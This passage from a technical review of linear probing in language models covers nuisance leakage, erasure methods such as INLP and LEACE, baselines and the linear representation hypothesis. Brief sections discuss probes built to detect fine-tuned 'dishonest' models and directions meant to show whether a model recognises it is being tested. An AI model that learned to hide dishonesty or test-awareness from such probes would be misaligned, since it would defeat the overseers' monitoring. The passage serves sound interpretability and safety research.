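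- **Counterfactual shift** is the average change in the score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the average gap between the two target classes.

The score T + 0.5N has the maximum leakage of 0.5, because long-named people always score higher than short-named people, and long-named countries always score higher than short-named countries. Its counterfactual shift is also 0.5. Klein measures the class gap on data where T and N are unrelated, so the gap is 1 in this example. On data with ρ = 0.9, the gap would be 1.4 and the shift would be 0.36, so the same probe would seem less sensitive.

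The conflict score is still a perfect 1, since Plato scores 1 and New Zealand 0.5. Real scores are noisy, so halving the gap between such subjects would usually cause errors that lower the conflict score. Klein treats this measure only as a stress test. A probe that read only N, with the sign reversed, would also get a perfect conflict score.

The next table gives the range of counterfactual shifts at ρ = 0.9 for only those probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, to within 0.01 AUROC. The number of such probes is in brackets.

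| Setting | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.54–0.83 (9) | 0.25–0.63 (8) |
| BiasBios | 0.09–0.42 (65) | 0.11–0.33 (61) |
| Amazon-Neg | 0.03–0.12 (45) | 0.02–0.11 (60) |
| Amazon-1P | 0.11–0.22 (27) | 0.06–0.25 (49) |

For Qwen on CEBaB, rewriting only the comments on food moved the score for service by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two classes. On BiasBios, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equally accurate, but some depended on gender more than four times as much as others. This dependence appeared even though the test people were probably almost all new to the probes, since Klein removed biographies that duplicated training texts.

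The most accurate probes were not consistently the least sensitive. The rank correlation between accuracy and counterfactual shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

A probe's dependence on a nuisance attribute seems to come more from the correlation in its own training data than from how often that attribute and the target go together in natural text. In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation appears in 64% of the negative ones and 30% of the positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Yet when Klein made both nuisances equally correlated with the target in training, the probes depended more on the first person, with a median shift of 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

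Decorrelated training supports this. At ρ = 0.5, the shifts of the most accurate probes were within 0.08 of zero on BiasBios and both Amazon settings, and between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen on CEBaB. These shifts are averages, so increases and decreases can cancel out. When the comments on food changed, the median Qwen probe's score for service still moved by 0.25 of the class gap in either direction, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits that changed neither attribute. The placebo edits were smaller, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the directions for food and service overlap in the activations, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83.

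The main weakness of the study is the quality of the edits. Klein kept an edit only if two language models approved it, and their agreement was poor to moderate. On CEBaB, which has human labels, 94% of the approved edits were correct. For negation, two other language models found that 12% to 22% of a sample of approved edits changed the meaning or broke the text. The results also cover only two models, of 7 and 9 billion parameters, and one nuisance at a time. A training correlation of 0.9 is artificial for the first person, but realistic for BiasBios, where 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women.

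A researcher can test for the effect of name length in a similar way, by comparing a domain probe's scores for "Curie" and "Marie Curie", or for "UK" and "United Kingdom". The comparison is imperfect because "Curie" alone could also mean Pierre Curie.

### Transfer to new wordings

A simpler check is to reword the test prompts and see whether the probe still works. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell the activations of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one. The AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases.

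Wording probably does not explain the whole drop. The same probes worked on a different set of exam questions, with an AUROC above 0.99 for four models and 0.91 for the smallest. Replacing individual words also lowered the score about as much as translating a question into another language and back. If the probes depended on wording, replacing individual words should have lowered the score less than translation did, and completely different questions should have lowered it more. The paraphrase test may have differed from training in some other way, such as how the text was prepared.

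The probes may have detected traces of fine-tuning rather than honesty. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of a model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still distinguish them with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. But the direction that separated these copies had little overlap with the honesty direction, so traces of fine-tuning probably don't fully explain the honesty probes' results.

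Other probes transfer well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether an answer is correct, with an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. The change in wording was an easy test, though, because it only added openings such as "Simply put" to the answers.

A probe can fail to transfer even when the information is still in the activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, probes trained to identify an altered sentence in a numbered list were right 20.6% to 28.9% of the time on new numbered lists, where chance is 11.1%. When the researchers removed the numbering, the same probes scored 11.1% to 12.2%. The activations may still have contained the location of the altered sentence, but along directions these probes did not use. Removing the numbering also shortened the text, which moved every sentence closer to the token the probe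 read.

A researcher can tell the two possibilities apart by training a new probe on the new format and testing it on held-out subjects. If the new probe succeeds, the information is present, but the old probe's direction was wrong for the new format. If the new probe also fails, the information has become harder to read linearly.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained probes in this way. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested separate probes on each version. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. It fell as the text became less predictable for the language model, which they measured by perplexity,

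exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each token uᵢ after the previous ones.

The scores fell in all four model families tested. Poor transfer between formats cannot explain the drop, because each probe was trained and tested on the same format. True and false statements had become harder to separate. This is less surprising for typos than for changes of word order, since a misspelt name may prevent the model from identifying the city a statement is about.

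### Erasing the nuisance

Linear erasure changes the activations so that linear probes can no longer read the nuisance. A researcher can then train the target probe on the altered activations, or use the same technique to test whether the language model's own behaviour depends on an attribute. One method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict the nuisance.
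2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w, h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w.
3. Train a new nuisance probe on h′, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.

After the second step, w·h′ is zero for every activation, so the first probe gives every subject the same score. The repetition is necessary because other directions may also encode the nuisance attribute.

INLP can remove the target attribute along with the nuisance when the two are correlated. If 90% of people have long names and 90% of countries have short ones, a perfect domain probe also predicts name length with 90% accuracy. INLP cannot reduce the accuracy for name length to chance while the domain is still readable, so it will eventually remove the domain too. Kumar and colleagues observed this in experiments on four data sets. The stronger the correlation, the more task information INLP removed, until the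 task classifier was no better than chance. Even when a classifier did not use the nuisance beforehand, INLP either made it depend on the nuisance or lowered its accuracy.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no repetition. Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix, and δ the difference between the mean activations of the two nuisance classes. The new activation is

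h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures how far h lies in the direction that distinguishes the nuisance classes, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. The fraction's average differs by exactly 1 between the two classes, so the subtraction makes their means identical. No linear probe for the nuisance can then have a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the activation.

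This guarantee does not make the target probe insensitive to the nuisance. Suppose that the activation is simply (T, N), with the same 90% correlation. Among subjects with long names 90% are people, and among those with short names 10% are, so δ is (0.8, 1). LEACE then turns the activation into

(T − 0.8(N − 0.5), 0.5).

A probe can still read the domain perfectly from the first coordinate, with a threshold of 0.5. But lengthening a name now lowers that coordinate by 0.8, so the erasure has introduced a strong dependence on name length in the opposite direction.

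Computing δ separately among people and among countries solves the problem in this example. Both differences are (0, 1), and removing that direction leaves T unchanged. Klein's nuisance-erased probe similarly removes the nuisance differences found within each target class, then fits a logistic regression.

Erasure reduced Qwen's counterfactual shift from 0.22 to 0.07 on BiasBios at ρ = 0.9 and from 0.17 to 0.07 on Amazon-1P, with no meaningful loss of accuracy on either dataset. On CEBaB, the shift fell from 0.83 to 0.34, but the data were insufficient to establish that the probes with and without erasure were equally accurate. Erasure therefore reduced the dependence on the nuisance but did not eliminate it. It requires a nuisance label for every training example and some examples of each of the four combinations of target and nuisance.

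The same labels can also help choose between probes. When Klein chose the Qwen probe with the best conflict score on development data, instead of the one with the best AUROC, the average shift on CEBaB fell from 0.69 to 0.54 with only standard probes as candidates. When the candidates also included erased probes, the shift fell to 0.34, and the AUROC fell by only 0.007.

### Crossed designs, balanced training and held-out wordings

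It is usually better to remove the correlation from the data before training. In a crossed design, every value of the target occurs with every value of the nuisance. The invented data set already crosses wording with subject and relation, but not relation with domain.

Crossing name length with domain would require about 25 people with one-word names, such as Plato and Pelé, and 25 countries with multi-word names, such as New Zealand and Costa Rica. This would also make conflict tests possible. In the original data, a test set of ten people and ten countries would contain only about two subjects that break the usual pattern. But people known by one name are unusually likely to be ancient thinkers, performers or footballers, so balancing name length can introduce another nuisance attribute.

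If there are not enough such subjects, the researcher can give the rare ones more weight. To give five short-named people as much total influence as 45 long-named people, the researcher would give each short-named person a weight of 5 and each long-named person a weight of 0.56. The results would then be about as variable as with 18 equally weighted people, by the usual formula (Σw)² / Σw².

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design to study what a user's request requires. Three yes-or-no labels, which together give eight classes, recorded whether the request needed outside information, whether it needed further processing such as a calculation, and whether it would change something, for example by making a booking. The researchers had a language model write one request from each class for each of 210 scenarios, so that knowing the scenario would not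 reveal the class. They kept all the requests from a scenario on the same side of the train-test split.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right for 94.02% of 920 test requests. The researchers also tried 220 requests with misleading wording. One asked how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" listed, which sounds like a request for live data, but the question itself contained the number. On these requests, the probes for all four language models still beat the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings by about 20 to 24 percentage points, so the probes recovered more than the obvious cues.

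However, two parts of the design allowed such cues. Only half of the 1,600 training requests came from the crossed scenarios. The rest came mainly from existing benchmarks, which were different for information requests and action requests. The labelling rule also assigned the action label based on explicit verbs such as "book", which tied the label to the wording by definition.

Testing several wordings in every combination can also show how far a result depends on any one of them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. For each of the 36 pairs, Noël computed the direction as the difference between the mean activations under the two wordings, keeping the task text the same.

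Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more tasks would therefore not have shown that the direction depended on the wording.

The choice of wording also changed the conclusions. Researchers have used the AUROC of such directions to ask whether larger models are better at recognising tests. In four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15. Noël estimated how reliably the scores ranked the four models (from 0 to 1). With one pair of wordings, reliability was 0.018, and no number of additional tasks could raise it above 0.021. With unlimited wordings, it could reach 0.541. These directions are differences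 of means, but a trained probe has the same problem if each class has only one wording.

For the invented data set, the researcher can hold out each of the five wordings in turn and should report the five scores separately. Accuracies of 95%, 94%, 93%, 95% and 60% average about 87%, but they suggest that the probe works well except on one wording. Five scores near 87% would instead suggest that the errors have little to do with wording.

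## How well would a probe do if the model had learned nothing?

A domain probe that scores 90% on held-out subjects may get part of that score from the text of the prompt rather than from anything the language model learned. A researcher can estimate that part by repeating the experiment on an untrained copy of the model. The comparison has to use held-out subjects, because a probe can score 100% on the probe's training data even when the labels are meaningless.

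### Why training accuracy is empty

Suppose that activations have d coordinates and that there are d + 1 training examples in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. For two classes, give each example a target yₙ of +1 or −1 and look for weights w and a constant b with

w·hₙ + b = yₙ

for every n. These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution for any choice of labels. Every score then has the correct sign, so the probe makes no errors. With more classes, the researcher solves one such system per class.

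A probe with 1,024 coordinates can fit any labels for 1,025 subjects, so it could fit the 200 invented subjects perfectly even if their domains were random. This ability declines gradually above 1,025 subjects. With 2,050, the probe can still perfectly fit half of all possible assignments of two labels.

A probe that memorises random labels for 160 training subjects can't use them to predict the labels of the other 40, so memorisation doesn't explain high held-out accuracy. But the input itself may contain the label. Even if a model only copied each token into its activations, a probe could recognise a new company by the word "Motors" in its name.

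### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What its score measures |
|---|---|
| Always the most common class | The effect of unequal class sizes |
| Labels permuted between subjects | Leaks and favourable choices in the procedure |
| Character counts, word counts or single words | What the text gives away without a model |
| Input embeddings | What the learned vocabulary contributes |
| Same architecture, random weights | What the network passes on without learning |

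For the permuted baseline, the researcher reassigns the domain labels among the 200 subjects, keeping one label for all 15 prompts about a subject, and repeats the whole procedure. This can expose a leak between the training and test sets. If both contained prompts about France, a probe could memorise France's new label and score far above 25%. The labels of the 3,000 rows should not be shuffled separately, because France would then have no single label to memorise and the leak would go unnoticed.

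Permuting the labels also shows how much choosing the layer on the test subjects inflates accuracy. At the last subject token of a name-first wording, with 40 test subjects, the best of 28 independent layers would score about 39% on permuted labels, so a best-layer score of 40% on the real labels would be close to what chance gives.

A text baseline can account for most of an apparently strong result. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, as after "The keys to the cabinet". The probe reached 93% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for a baseline that always gave the more common answer. But a baseline that used only the last token before the verb scored 84.7%, which reduced the probe's advantage from 26 points to 8.

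The choice of sentences probably helped this baseline. Every sentence had at least one noun between the subject and the verb that differed from the subject in number. A text that ends in a singular noun such as "cabinet" is therefore likely to have a plural subject. This selection was meant to make the task harder, but it also made the subject's number easier to predict from word counts.

Sometimes a researcher can remove the easy part from the target instead. Wang and colleagues also trained probes to predict how likely a token is after the token before it. The logarithm of this probability splits exactly into two terms,

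log p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = log p(xₜ) + PMI(xₜ; xₜ₋₁).

The first term is how common the token is, and the second, the pointwise mutual information, is what the previous token adds. In Pythia-1B, a probe on the best layer predicted the sum with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.824 and the second term alone with an R² of 0.625. With two previous tokens, R² was 0.764 for the full probability but 0.179 for what the earlier token added, so most of the success on these longer sequences came from the simpler components.

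### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. As Wang and colleagues apply the method, every word type gets a random label from the distribution of real labels. "Of" might become a verb, and it then stays a verb wherever it occurs. The selectivity of a probe is

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task.

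A part-of-speech probe that scores 95% could owe nearly all of that score to memorising words if its control scores 90%, but not if the control scores 40%.

The check matters most for large probes. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. The probes had 130,246 inputs, while the corpus had only about 252,000 tokens. They therefore repeated the training with a random tag for each word type and compared the features with the input embeddings. They conclude that memorised words do not explain their results.

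The control task loses most of its value under a subject-disjoint split. If the researcher gives each of the 200 invented subjects a random domain, the 160 training subjects contain no information about the labels of the other 40. The control probe therefore scores 25% whether or not it has memorised its training labels. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 25 points, so it ranks probes and layers exactly as accuracy does. The control has become the permuted-label baseline, which can reveal a leak but can't measure memorisation.

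In Wang and colleagues' seven classification tasks, the training and test sets share words, so a control probe can do well by memorizing them. For the length of the grammatical link between two words, and for a word's depth in the sentence structure, selectivity was negative at every stage of the model's training. The control label depends only on the word, which is easy to read from the activation, while the real label depends on the rest of the sentence. The negative values therefore mean that the control task was easier, and don't show that the probe failed.

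In the five tasks about token frequencies, no token sequence that defines a label occurs in both sets, and the control R² was always negative. R² falls below zero when predictions are worse than simply giving the mean. Suppose that the predictions ŷ are unrelated to the targets y but have the same mean. The average squared error is then Var(y) + Var(ŷ), so

R² = 1 − [Var(y) + Var(ŷ)] / Var(y) = −Var(ŷ) / Var(y).

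The control scores were negative, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. For some tasks, selectivity exceeded 1, the highest possible R². The best probe for token frequency in Pythia-1B had an R² of 0.886, so a control score below −0.114 would push selectivity above 1. The formula also shows that unstable control probes inflate selectivity, and the effect grows as their predictions vary more. For new subjects, the real and control scores are more informative side by side than as a difference.

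A control task can still be useful if its random labels are assigned by a feature that appears in both the training and test sets. For singular and plural verbs, Wang and colleagues made sure that the full text before a verb never appeared in both sets, but they assigned control labels by the last token of that text, which could appear in both. With the invented data set, a researcher could assign a random domain to each initial letter, so that names beginning with F count as films and names beginning with P count as companies. A high control score on new subjects would show that the probe can learn an arbitrary spelling rule.

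### The same network with random weights

An untrained network does not erase its input. By the update rule for transformer layers, the activation after layer L is

h(i, L) = h(i, 0) + Σ [a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)],

where the sum runs over layers 1 to L. The initial vector h(i, 0) is still one of the terms. Unless the additions cancel or swamp it, a linear probe can find directions in which it remains readable, even if the additions come from random weights. These direct paths from one layer to the next are called residual connections.

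Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, found an extreme case. Their model is a transformer that fills in missing cells in databases with several linked tables, not a language model. They trained four copies on different synthetic databases and probed for the type of data in a cell, its table, the table it links to and the number of links in its row. Probes on the model with random weights already scored at or near the maximum for all four properties. Any gain from pretraining was less than 0.014, and two of the copies scored lower after it.

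Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the residual connections and to the input, which already specifies the links between tables. An accuracy of 99% on such a property would be almost no evidence of what the model had learned. But scrambling the links between tables raised the prediction error of one copy by 83.6%, compared with 4.9% for random weights and 3.4% to 6.1% for the other three copies. The probes did not detect this difference. Dubey and colleagues suggest probing instead for something that the cell's own input does not contain, such as a property of the values in a linked row.

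Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) chose a target of this kind in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. Each example pairs a sentence with a question such as "Who took a walk?", and the probe has to mark the answer, for instance "the dog". The probe scores every token twice, as the start of the answer and as the end. F1 measures the overlap between the marked and correct words. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small language models on Wikipedia text and compared three conditions.

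| Parameters outside the embeddings | Random weights (F1) | Pretrained and frozen (F1) | All weights trained on the task (F1) | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The last column is their normalised emergence score,

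E = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 full − F1 random).

The score is 0 when pretraining adds nothing to random weights and 1 when the frozen model does as well as one trained on the task. It falls as models get larger, even though the gain from pretraining grows from about 12 to 19 points, because the denominator, the gap between random weights and a model trained on the task, grows faster, from about 20 to 40 points. The falling score therefore does not mean that larger models learn less about the task in pretraining.

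The models were only partly frozen. Griffiths and Musolesi fixed the transformer layers but kept training the token embeddings, because the input uses a separator token that the models had not seen in that role during pretraining. The embeddings have about 23 million parameters in the largest model, compared with 1,536 weights in the linear part of the probe. The random-weight models had the same trainable embeddings, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But trainable embeddings may help more when the layers above them are pretrained, and the pretrained models' gain over the random-weight ones would then include some learning on the task itself.

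A stricter version trained only the separator's embedding and the linear part. The gain over random weights fell to 2.7 points for the second-largest model and 3.6 for the largest, and was not statistically significant for the two smaller ones. Griffiths and Musolesi reply that a single token gives little room to adapt to the task, especially in models with two or four layers. That is plausible, but it means that 3.6 and 18.6 points are both defensible estimates of how much the pretrained layers contribute in the largest model. There is separate evidence that the layers contribute something, since probes on the embeddings stayed about 10 F1 points below probes on the transformer layers during pretraining.

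Freshly initialised weights differ from trained ones in their sizes as well as their arrangement. An informal experiment avoided this problem by shuffling a trained model's weights. In the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* and the discussion below it, Marks (2024) described training probes on a "reset" LLaMA-2-13B, in which the values of each parameter were shuffled along the last dimension. A repeat of the experiment would need a new order for every row of the embedding matrix, because using one order for all rows would preserve the distances between token embeddings, and with them part of what the model had learned.

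Some of Marks's probes scored below 50% on questions with two answers. Marks had trained them on 2,400 statements about cities (80% of 3,000), each with 5,120 coordinates, so they could fit any labels. Marks attributes the low scores to true and false statements about a place being equally common in the full data. If most of the true statements about India were in the training set, most of the statements about India left for the test would be false. The same kind of leak lowered Yen's accuracy to 0.244.

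Marks then tried 10,000 texts with simpler labels, mainly to check that the low scores would not recur with more data. Marks says a better test would need features that do not depend on a single token and that the trained model clearly represents linearly. Dubey and colleagues give similar advice. The experiment has not been peer reviewed, and it is more useful as a warning about small random splits than as a measurement of what LLaMA-2-13B learned.

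A comparison with random weights is more informative when the trained model fails to beat them. In that case there is no reason to credit training with the probe's result, whereas an advantage for the trained model could still come from its embeddings alone. A researcher can separate these explanations by scoring several baselines on the same held-out subjects. In the earlier example, a domain probe scored 85% with the trained input embeddings and 95% at the best layer. If it also scores 45% with letter counts and 50% with random weights throughout, surface features and the untrained network account for up to 25 of the 70 points above chance, and the trained input embeddings for another 35.

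This division is only approximate, because the same subject may be easy for several reasons. A random network can also do more than preserve its input, since a theorem on random features shows that wide random layers can make new combinations of inputs linearly readable. The researcher should choose the penalty separately for each baseline, because a penalty that suits trained activations may be too strong or too weak for random ones, which would exaggerate the benefit of training.

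### Should a simpler probe count for more?

Control tasks penalise probes that memorise easily, which favours simple probes. Researchers disagree about whether simplicity should matter. One argument for simplicity is that a powerful probe might learn the attribute during its own training, so its success would reveal little about the activations.

Description length, which Voita and Titov applied to probing in 2020, puts a number on the effort that a probe needs. Imagine that two people both have the activations for 160 subjects, but only one has the domain labels and must send them to the other. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or 320 bits in total. With a probe, the sender transmits a first block of labels in full, and both people train the same probe on it. The next block then costs only

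−Σ log₂ p(yₙ|hₙ)

bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Both people retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process continues. The table shows invented costs for two layers.

| Subjects | Layer A (bits) | Layer B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Next 10 | 12 | 19 |
| Next 20 | 14 | 32 |
| Next 40 | 16 | 40 |
| Last 80 | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **78** | **127** |

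Probes on the two layers eventually perform equally well, but the probe on layer A needs fewer examples. Each probe predicts a block before training on it, and each subject occurs in only one block, so every prediction concerns a new subject. Description length can therefore distinguish layers under a subject-disjoint split, where selectivity is no more informative than accuracy.

Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their part-of-speech probes on Pythia-410M, though they did not compute description lengths. Median accuracy was 82% with about 177,000 training words and 72% with about 2,800. The probes thus needed few examples to recover most of the information, although the training and test sets shared words.

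Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. If T is the attribute and R the activation, the mutual information between them is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the activation, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's cross-entropy is on average at least H(T|R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activations contain about the attribute. With four equally common domains, H(T) is 2 bits. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on new subjects therefore gives a lower bound of about 1.7 bits, while one with 0.8 bits gives about 1.2. On this view, choosing the second probe because it is simpler gives a worse estimate.

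The same theory implies that the prompt contains at least as much information about the domain as any layer does, because activations are computed from the prompt and no computation can add information about the domain to its input. A probe of unlimited power could therefore map the word "France" in the prompt straight to the answer. Layers can, however, make the information easier or harder for a probe to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, but object that "ease" has no agreed definition. They propose comparing an activation with a simpler representation, such as a fixed vector for each word, which is much the same as the input-embedding baseline.

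The two sides are partly measuring different things. Someone who wants to know whether a layer contains any trace of the domain should use the best available probe. Testing whether the layer puts countries on one side of a flat boundary and people on the other requires a linear probe, because a more powerful one could separate them without such a boundary. For held-out subjects, the disagreement also matters less in practice than the theory suggests. A large network trained on only 160 names, none of them Peru, can't have memorized Peru's label, so it too must rely on something that Peru's activation shares with those of the training countries.

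## Does a successful linear probe show that the attribute is stored linearly?

Researchers often treat an accurate linear probe as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in 2022 for the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, and found that its meaning varied between papers.

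In its weak form, the hypothesis is that a linear readout exists. There are weights W and constants b for which Wh + b predicts the attribute with little error, and a probe that works on new data is direct evidence of this. The strong form concerns how the activations are organised. It can mean that the attribute is a main direction, which accounts for a large share of the differences between activations. It can also mean that attributes combine by addition, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes as

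f(x) = Az(x),

where f(x) is the activation for the text x. Each column of A is the vector of one feature, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present, with most entries zero. Lee and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction, namely whether all features or only some of them are directions.

The weak form can hold even when the attribute accounts for little of the variance in the activations. Suppose that activations have 100 coordinates. On one of them, countries average +1 and people average −1, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 99 each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to domain. A probe that uses only the informative coordinate makes a mistake when the noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens for about one subject in 3.5 million. But if countries and people are equally common, the difference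 between them contributes only 1 to a total variance of 100.04, or about 1%.

A probe still has to find that coordinate. With 160 training subjects, a probe that used the difference between the two class means would also give weight to chance differences on the other 99 coordinates, and would classify about 89% of new subjects correctly.

### Reading attributes from random features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a linear readout may exist simply because the activations have many coordinates. They rely on a theorem about random features, which are randomly chosen nonlinear functions of the input, such as cosines with random frequencies. One can write a sufficiently smooth attribute as a weighted average over all such functions. A sample of d functions approximates this average in the way an opinion poll approximates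 the opinion of a population, and the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. A linear readout with an error of at most ε exists with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

Here k is the number of attributes, K is the largest value a feature can take, and R measures how complicated the attributes are. If k, K and R are all 1, then 1,000 random features are enough for an error of 0.01 with 90% probability.

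The theorem is a weaker objection to probes on unseen subjects than it may seem, because it guarantees that suitable weights exist but not that a probe could find them from 160 training subjects. It also requires the attribute to vary smoothly with the input. The position of a shape in a picture does, but the domain of a name hardly varies smoothly with its spelling, since "Peru" is a country and "Pelé" is a footballer.

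### Predicting the activation from the attribute

Kutluozen and colleagues define a strict version of the main-direction claim, which they call a linear world model. Let z be the attributes, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and they are uncorrelated. The activation is

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + e(x),

where μ is the mean activation and e(x) is everything that no linear function of z can explain. The model is a linear world model of z, with residual level σ², if the variance of e is at most σ² times the variance of Wz. In the example with 100 coordinates, σ² would have to be about 99, while a value near 0 would mean that the activations contain almost nothing but the attributes.

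An ordinary probe predicts the attribute from the activation. To test for a linear world model, Kutluozen and colleagues also predict the activation from the attribute. The reverse R² is

R²(rev) = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − μ‖².

For a categorical attribute such as domain, the best prediction of an activation is the mean activation for its domain. The reverse R² is the variance between the domain means divided by the total variance. In the example, it is 0.01, while the ordinary (forward) R² is 0.96.

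A low reverse R² is hard to interpret without knowing its maximum possible value. Attributes with r independent dimensions can account for at most r directions, so the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the r leading principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary most. In the example this maximum is 1.04%, and the domain reaches 96% of it. If one unrelated coordinate had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the maximum would rise to 3.9% and the domain would reach only 25% of it, even though the domain itself had not changed.

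Spectral concentration measures whether the leading components are functions of the attributes. The researcher rescales the r leading components to equal variance and averages the fraction of each component's variance that the attributes explain linearly. It can also change abruptly. In the example it is 0.96, but it falls to 0 with the variance-4 coordinate, because that coordinate becomes the leading component.

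Kutluozen and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. They first tried all these measures in a simulation where the attributes were two known random numbers between −1 and 1. They passed the numbers through 256 fixed random cosines and then a small neural network. They left some networks at their random weights and trained others so that a linear readout would recover the two numbers. Some training runs used weight decay, which penalises large weights. The table gives the results for networks with 1,024 output features.

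| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Forward R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Forward R² does not distinguish the three networks. Weight decay probably raises reverse R² because a readout needs large weights to recover an attribute from a direction with little variance. Penalising those weights favours a network whose activations vary a lot along the attribute directions.

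Much of the random network's low score of 0.2 comes from its activations being spread over many directions. Its two leading components contain only about 25% of the variance, which limits its score to about 0.25, and it reaches around 80% of that limit.

### Results for real models

The tests on real models all used vision models. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals and probed for their 12 position coordinates. They drew each scene in two visual styles, underwater and Wild West. The table compares pretrained DINOv3-B/16, which has 768 numbers per activation, with a random-weight baseline of the same architecture.

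| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Pretraining clearly made the positions account for more of the activations, but still far from most of them. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the model lies between a linear world model and a collection of random features. They did not expect a linear world model, since a general-purpose model is likely to represent much else besides positions. Reverse R² can even be lower in larger models. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17, while forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91.

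A high reverse R² is not evidence of learning either. On dSprites, a data set of single shapes on a plain background, the pretrained model had a forward R² of 0.42 and a reverse R² of 0.09, while the random model had 0.16 and 0.61. Position and size account for much of the variation in such simple pictures, so a network whose representations stay close to its input can have a high reverse R². For the scenes with people and animals, a linear probe on the raw pixels reached a forward R² of 0.995, higher than the pretrained model's.

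These figures cannot be carried over to language models. In the invented data set, a low reverse R² for domain would not be surprising, because the activations also have to distinguish 200 subjects, 12 relations and five wordings.

### Curved codes and crowded ones

A low reverse R² can also occur when an activation encodes the attribute faithfully but along a curve. Lee and colleagues cite work that found circular codes for the days of the week in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. Suppose an activation consists of two coordinates that place the seven days evenly around a circle. It encodes only the day, and a seven-way linear probe can identify every day. But if the researcher numbers the days from 1 to 7, the forward R² is only 0.66 and the reverse R² is 0.33. If the researcher instead describes each day by the sine and cosine of its angle, both R² values are 1.

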